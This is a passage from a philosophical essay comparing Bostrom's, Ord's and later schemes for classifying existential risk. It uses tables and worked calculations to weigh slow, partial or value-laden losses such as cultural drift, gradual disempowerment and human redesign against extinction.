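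*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced these categories with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The new categories are defined in relation to technological maturity, when economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". It achieves only a small part of the value that was possible, and nobody can feasibly correct this later. Bostrom acknowledges that calling a future flawed requires a value judgement, whereas identifying extinction or stagnation does not.

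Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes three outcomes humanity could be locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's *Dystopia*, he divides dystopias of this last kind by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one.

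The table applies the three schemes to six outcomes. A few of the placements are Bostrom's own, and the rest follow from the definitions.

| Outcome | Bostrom in 2002 | Bostrom in 2013 | Ord in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| A dictator uses AI surveillance to rule for ever | Crunch or shriek | Stagnation or flawed realisation | Enforced dystopia |
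| Competition destroys everything people enjoy, against everyone's wishes | Whimper, if the competitors are posthuman | Flawed realisation, if technology is mature | Undesired dystopia |
| Huxley's contented citizens never change | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Desired dystopia |
| People live well on Earth for a billion years with roughly today's technology | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Depends on what humanity's potential includes |
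| People prosper, but no wild places remain | Endurable | Depends on the value of nature | Depends on the value of nature |

Ord's scheme suits the critics best, because they can use it without wanting people to become posthuman. The idea of a desired dystopia also covers the fear that people might come to like what has happened to them. But Ord's standard of severity is so demanding that a comfortable civilisation that had lost half of what people now value would not meet it. Such a civilisation would be much worse than it could have been, but would still have more than "little or no value".

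### Four tests

Bostrom rates risks by scope, severity and probability. Permanence deserves a separate test, because the arguments against technological civilisation differ so much on it.

| Form of the argument | Scope | Severity | Permanence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive products | Billions of users | Small for most people | Low while users and governments can still act | Already happening |
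| Multipolar traps | Global if nobody can enforce limits | Minor to total | High only if nobody can coordinate any more | Common on a small scale, unknown on a global one |
| Cultural drift | Global | Repeated decline | Disputed, since civilisation might recover each time | Birth rates are falling, but the rest is a forecast |
| Gradual disempowerment | Global | Disputed if people stay rich, extreme if they lose necessities | High, because people would have lost their leverage | Depends on AI that can do nearly all human work |
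| Treating people and nature as material | Most of the world | Depends on the worth of what people overlook | Low if people can learn to see differently | Partly here already |
| Redesign of human desires | Perhaps one country at first | Possibly total | Very high, since nobody affected would want to reverse it | Not yet possible on this scale |
| Ecological damage | Global | Extreme for many wild species, uncertain for people | Total for extinct species, very long for the climate | Under way, though Ord thought an existential catastrophe unlikely |

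The harms with the best evidence tend to be either not severe enough or not permanent enough to count as existential risks. Those that would be both severe and permanent mostly depend on technology that does not exist yet. This does not make them unlikely, but phone use and falling birth rates are little evidence of an existential risk.

Whether cultural drift counts as an existential risk may depend on whether the damage is permanent. Hanson expects civilisation to rise and fall repeatedly, which resembles what Bostrom calls recurrent collapse. Bostrom doubts that such a pattern could continue indefinitely. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation every time, too weak to kill everyone, and impossible for any later society to learn to avoid. If each cycle had a 10% chance of breaking the pattern, the chance of it lasting 50 cycles would be about 0.5%. However, the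 pattern might end in extinction, and rebuilding could be harder than the first rise if civilisation had already burned the most accessible coal and oil.

Nobody has a reliable probability for most of the rows. Bostrom argues that this is no reason for comfort, because an analysis that finds a tiny risk may be mistaken. If a study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the study is badly wrong and the true chance is one in a hundred, then the overall chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the study's estimate. This is a good reason not to dismiss a poorly understood danger, but it applies to warnings with weak evidence as well as those with strong evidence, so we cannot use it to decide which deserve attention.

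### The case for counting slow losses

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, but under Bostrom's definition it can be slow. Ord seems stricter. In a passage quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), he reserves "catastrophe" for one decisive event, which would exclude a series of smaller events that add up to something bad. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because a slow decline can contain a decisive moment, such as the last year in which people could have reversed it, even if nobody noticed it at the time.

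Kasirzadeh objects that researchers usually treat AI's existential and social risks as separate subjects. In 2023, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's worries were different from his and not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh instead proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

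A society might start with 100 units of resilience and survive any shock that removes fewer units than it has left. Each year, small disruptions remove 3 units and repairs restore 2. After 60 years the society has 40 units left, and a war that removes 50 destroys it, though it would have survived the same war at the start. Someone who studied only the war would miss the decline that left the society unable to survive it. If repairs restored 3 units a year, however, resilience would stay at 100. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on harm outpacing repair, and showing this is much harder than showing that the harms exist.

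The scenario Kasirzadeh describes also ends in collapse. The argument supports the claim that ordinary social harms can lead to an existential catastrophe, but it gives less support to fears of a stable and prosperous society in which people have lost control or stopped caring about the right things.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, likewise accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes to avoid but think researchers have considered too few ways they could come about. They describe existential risk as hazard multiplied by vulnerability and exposure. For an engineered virus, the hazard is the virus, vulnerability might include public distrust of health authorities, and exposure depends on how the virus could reach people. If these are scored at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.04. Halving either the hazard or the vulnerability would reduce it to 0.02.

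The formula is crude, because a measure that reduces one factor can increase another. Liu, Lauta and Maas give the example of AI surveillance, which might catch someone building a biological weapon but could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. It might also reveal nuclear forces that countries had thought were safely hidden, which would make deterrence less stable. Still, the formula gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about weak institutions, whether or not they could be an existential risk by themselves.

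Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the long-term future go well, offers a different argument. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from flourishing, which means how good the future is if humanity survives. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance of surviving by the level of flourishing.

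In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation achieves 10% of the value of the best feasible future, so the expected value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. On these figures, improving surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* concludes that there is "more at stake when it comes to flourishing than when it comes to survival".

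The comparison is between completely solving each problem, and nobody knows how to do either. MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving the long-term future the strongest objection to his argument, and he claims only that flourishing deserves roughly the same priority as survival. He also sets a very high standard by defining the best feasible future as one better than 99.99% of the possibilities. A future could be wonderful compared with today and still be only 10% as good as that.

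The argument does not show that civilisational misalignment is an existential risk, because MacAskill reserves that term for threats to survival and other near-total losses. It may be more useful to critics of technological civilisation than an argument that did show this, since they can use it to argue that a partial loss matters enormously without calling it an existential catastrophe.

### The case against

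An asteroid that kills everyone leaves nothing human, but slower losses can be partial, so classifying them requires a scale of severity. In a revised version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) ask how much potential must disappear before the loss is "drastic", and how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. The standard definitions do not answer either question. Suppose that in 2200 people live to 120 but rarely form close friendships, and do not miss them. Two observers could agree on every fact about how these people live, yet one might judge that they have lost 5% of what makes life good and the other that they have lost 80%.

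It is also hard to say when a slow loss becomes irreversible. Kasirzadeh discusses ways of setting critical thresholds, including historical comparisons, expert agreement and regular monitoring, but leaves evaluating them to later work. Without a threshold, one critic can claim that the point of no return passed in 1800 and another that it will come in 2100, and nobody can show that either is wrong. Governments also have no deadline for acting. They can agree by treaty to limit the concentration of a gas in the air, but no measurement shows when people are about to lose control of their institutions.

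The concept could also become too broad, covering any serious social problem. Kasirzadeh's list of AI's social risks includes discrimination and leaks of personal data. These are serious wrongs that could weaken a society's resilience, but so could bad schools or a sharp rise in divorce. If everything that strains a society counts as an existential risk, people can no longer use the term to decide what to do first.

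Ord offers a partial solution by distinguishing direct risks from risk factors, which make a direct risk more likely or more dangerous. Much of what critics describe seems to be a risk factor. For example, a country whose politicians cannot look beyond the next election may handle a pandemic badly, even if their short-sightedness does not by itself bring the country close to extinction. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies well enough to separate the two categories cleanly, and that it is more useful to ask how much something adds to the overall danger. They are right that the categories are hard to separate. Still, their question is easier to answer for some things than for others, and calling political short-sightedness a risk factor at least makes clear that one would have to investigate whether it makes direct risks more likely or more dangerous.

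Some critics think the concept of existential risk is already too narrow. *Calamity Theory*, a book on the philosophy of existential risk, objects in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", which excludes dangers that would cause mass suffering. But Bostrom did not regard endurable disasters as acceptable. He thought a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be extremely horrible, even though humanity could eventually recover. The objection is stronger against his ranking of priorities, because he warned that moral effort could be wasted on "feel-good projects", a phrase that people trying to end a famine might fairly resent.

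The practical objection to widening the category is that vague dangers could crowd out better-defined ones. Officials who work on nuclear war can count warheads and set up hotlines, and those who work on pandemics can stockpile vaccines. An official responsible for preventing the loss of human values would struggle to explain what success would look like after five years. Liu, Lauta and Maas worry about the opposite mistake, in which politicians adopt a neat technical fix as a symbolic gesture and leave institutional weaknesses unaddressed. Both mistakes are possible, but neither is a reason to make one office responsible for both kinds of danger. Governments can strengthen competition law or protect elections without first deciding that this prevents an existential catastrophe.

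### Comparing the losses in numbers

A simple calculation shows why people concerned with the long-term future care so much about permanence. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, each equally good, the expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the share of value lost and by the share of the future affected.

| Danger | Probability | Value lost | Share of the future affected | Expected loss |
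|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 1% | All | All | 1% |
| A slightly worse future for ever | 20% | One tenth | All | 2% |
| A severe setback for 500 years | 20% | One half | 0.05% | 0.005% |

By this calculation, the permanent loss of a tenth is twice as bad as the risk of extinction, though most people would barely call it a catastrophe. The setback is only 1/200 as bad as the risk of extinction, even though it would ruin some twenty generations. Someone who accepts the calculation should therefore put much more effort into preventing small permanent losses than large temporary ones.

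It is usually unclear whether a slow loss will be permanent. If there were only a one in ten chance that the slightly worse future would last, and people otherwise recovered within 500 years, its expected loss would fall from 2% to about 0.2%. It would match the expected loss from the extinction risk only if the chance of permanence were about one in two. Critics of technological civilisation often argue at length that a change is bad but say little about why later generations could not undo it, although this calculation depends as much on the second point as on the first.

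The result also depends heavily on assuming that humanity would otherwise last for a million years. If each year instead carried a 0.1% chance of extinction from some unrelated cause, humanity could expect to last about a thousand years, and the next 500 would contain about 39% of the expected value. The setback would reduce the total expected value by 3.9%, more than either of the other dangers would. One therefore cannot conclude from the table that temporary disasters are unimportant unless one is already confident that humanity has a very long future.

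Bostrom estimates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. His estimate rises to 10^52 lives if civilisation spread through space and ran minds on computers. Compared with that larger future, a billion good years on Earth would be almost as great a failure as extinction tomorrow.

These sums assume that value can be added up across people and centuries, that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and that more good lives are better. Bostrom states such assumptions and calls them a simplification. The table also assumes that someone can say what a tenth of the value of human life is. The 20% probability is also invented, and nobody has the evidence for a better number. The arithmetic helps show which assumptions matter, but a government cannot use it to determine whether civilisational misalignment is twice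 as bad as a pandemic.

### When one side's success is the other's catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp think assumptions of this kind have shaped the whole field. They call its dominant outlook a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that people will become posthuman, the aim of maximising total wellbeing, and the belief that the distant future should often take priority. They point out that on Bostrom's definition, a billion years of equal and sustainable life on Earth is an existential catastrophe if technology stops improving. Few people would agree. Most philosophers do not share the underlying ethics either. In a survey cited by Cremer and Kemp, fewer than a quarter favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results.

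Cremer and Kemp concede that unpopular views can be correct. Their stronger point is that a small, wealthy group should not decide for everyone which futures are worth protecting. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take a long time to reflect on its potential. Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot identify threats to their potential until they have some idea of what it is. This is a serious problem for judging whether a dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe, but it hardly applies to extinction, which removes nearly every future that anyone might choose.

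One proposal is to study extinction separately from the ethics of different kinds of society. That would work well for asteroids and viruses, but it would leave most of the debate about civilisational misalignment on the ethical side, because the dispute is largely about which societies are good. Scientists could still estimate how likely a change was and whether anyone could reverse it, but the public would have to debate whether it was a loss.

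Hecker's Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), raises a more basic objection. Drawing on Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and the German philosopher Günther Anders, Hecker argues that existential risk research turns the future into a "technological optimisation problem", with whatever is technically possible as the benchmark. Bostrom's definition of technological maturity, which refers to productivity and control over nature, supports this reading. These are almost exactly what Leo XIV means by the technocratic paradigm. If the critics of technology are right, existential risk research set out to protect humanity but measures success by the way of thinking that is harming it.

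Bostrom has a good answer to part of this objection. He values productivity and control because people could use them to create long and fulfilling lives, and his category of flawed realisation covers civilisations that could have both and waste them. One of his examples is a rich and capable future run by machines without consciousness, in which nobody is left to enjoy the wealth. But he still judges each future by how much of the possible value it captures. Someone who thinks a good human life is complete even if the universe could contain something more valuable will not accept that test. They may still need to count the lives saved when choosing between vaccines and care homes, but this does not commit them to treating the future as a resource for producing as much value as possible.

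The disagreement is sharpest over human nature. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including descendants who are no longer members of our species. He thinks such a change might be very desirable, and that permanently ruling it out "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Lewis and Jonas, by contrast, feared that people with power over their descendants would end genuinely human life.

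In one possible version of 2300, everyone's descendants live for a thousand years, feel no grief and have no interest in raising children. In another, a worldwide ban that can never be lifted has kept human beings much as they are now. Bostrom might count the first future as a success, depending on what else those long lives contained, and he could count the second as a catastrophe. A defender of human nature could reverse both verdicts. More accurate estimates of how likely each future is would not settle the disagreement, because they would still disagree about which one is the catastrophe.

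Bostrom's views overlap with those of critics of redesign. He wants people to reach greater power without corrupting their values along the way, so he has reason to fear a redesign that makes people docile. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards the future of humanity as a shared project that is worth continuing partly because of its connection with its past. On that view, a universe full of happy strangers who had inherited nothing from us might still be a loss. Critics of redesign can use Adams's argument to defend continuity without claiming that every natural trait is good.

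Uncertainty about values also gives both sides a reason to avoid irreversible choices. Bostrom applies this to wild species: people who are unsure whether biodiversity matters for its own sake, but sure that losing it would do no good, have a reason to prevent the loss. The same reasoning does not settle the question of enhancement, because Bostrom thinks enhancement might do a great deal of good. But the reasoning does favour bans that later generations can lift and treatments that people can stop over permanent ones.

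In 2002 Bostrom considered the possibility that a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today. If so, even a temporary ban would be an existential disaster if it caused a delay of eighty years, because almost all of them would die before they could become posthuman. He left open whether to define a desirable future that way. Only people who want to become posthuman would stand to lose from the delay, since they might miss the chance of a much longer life.
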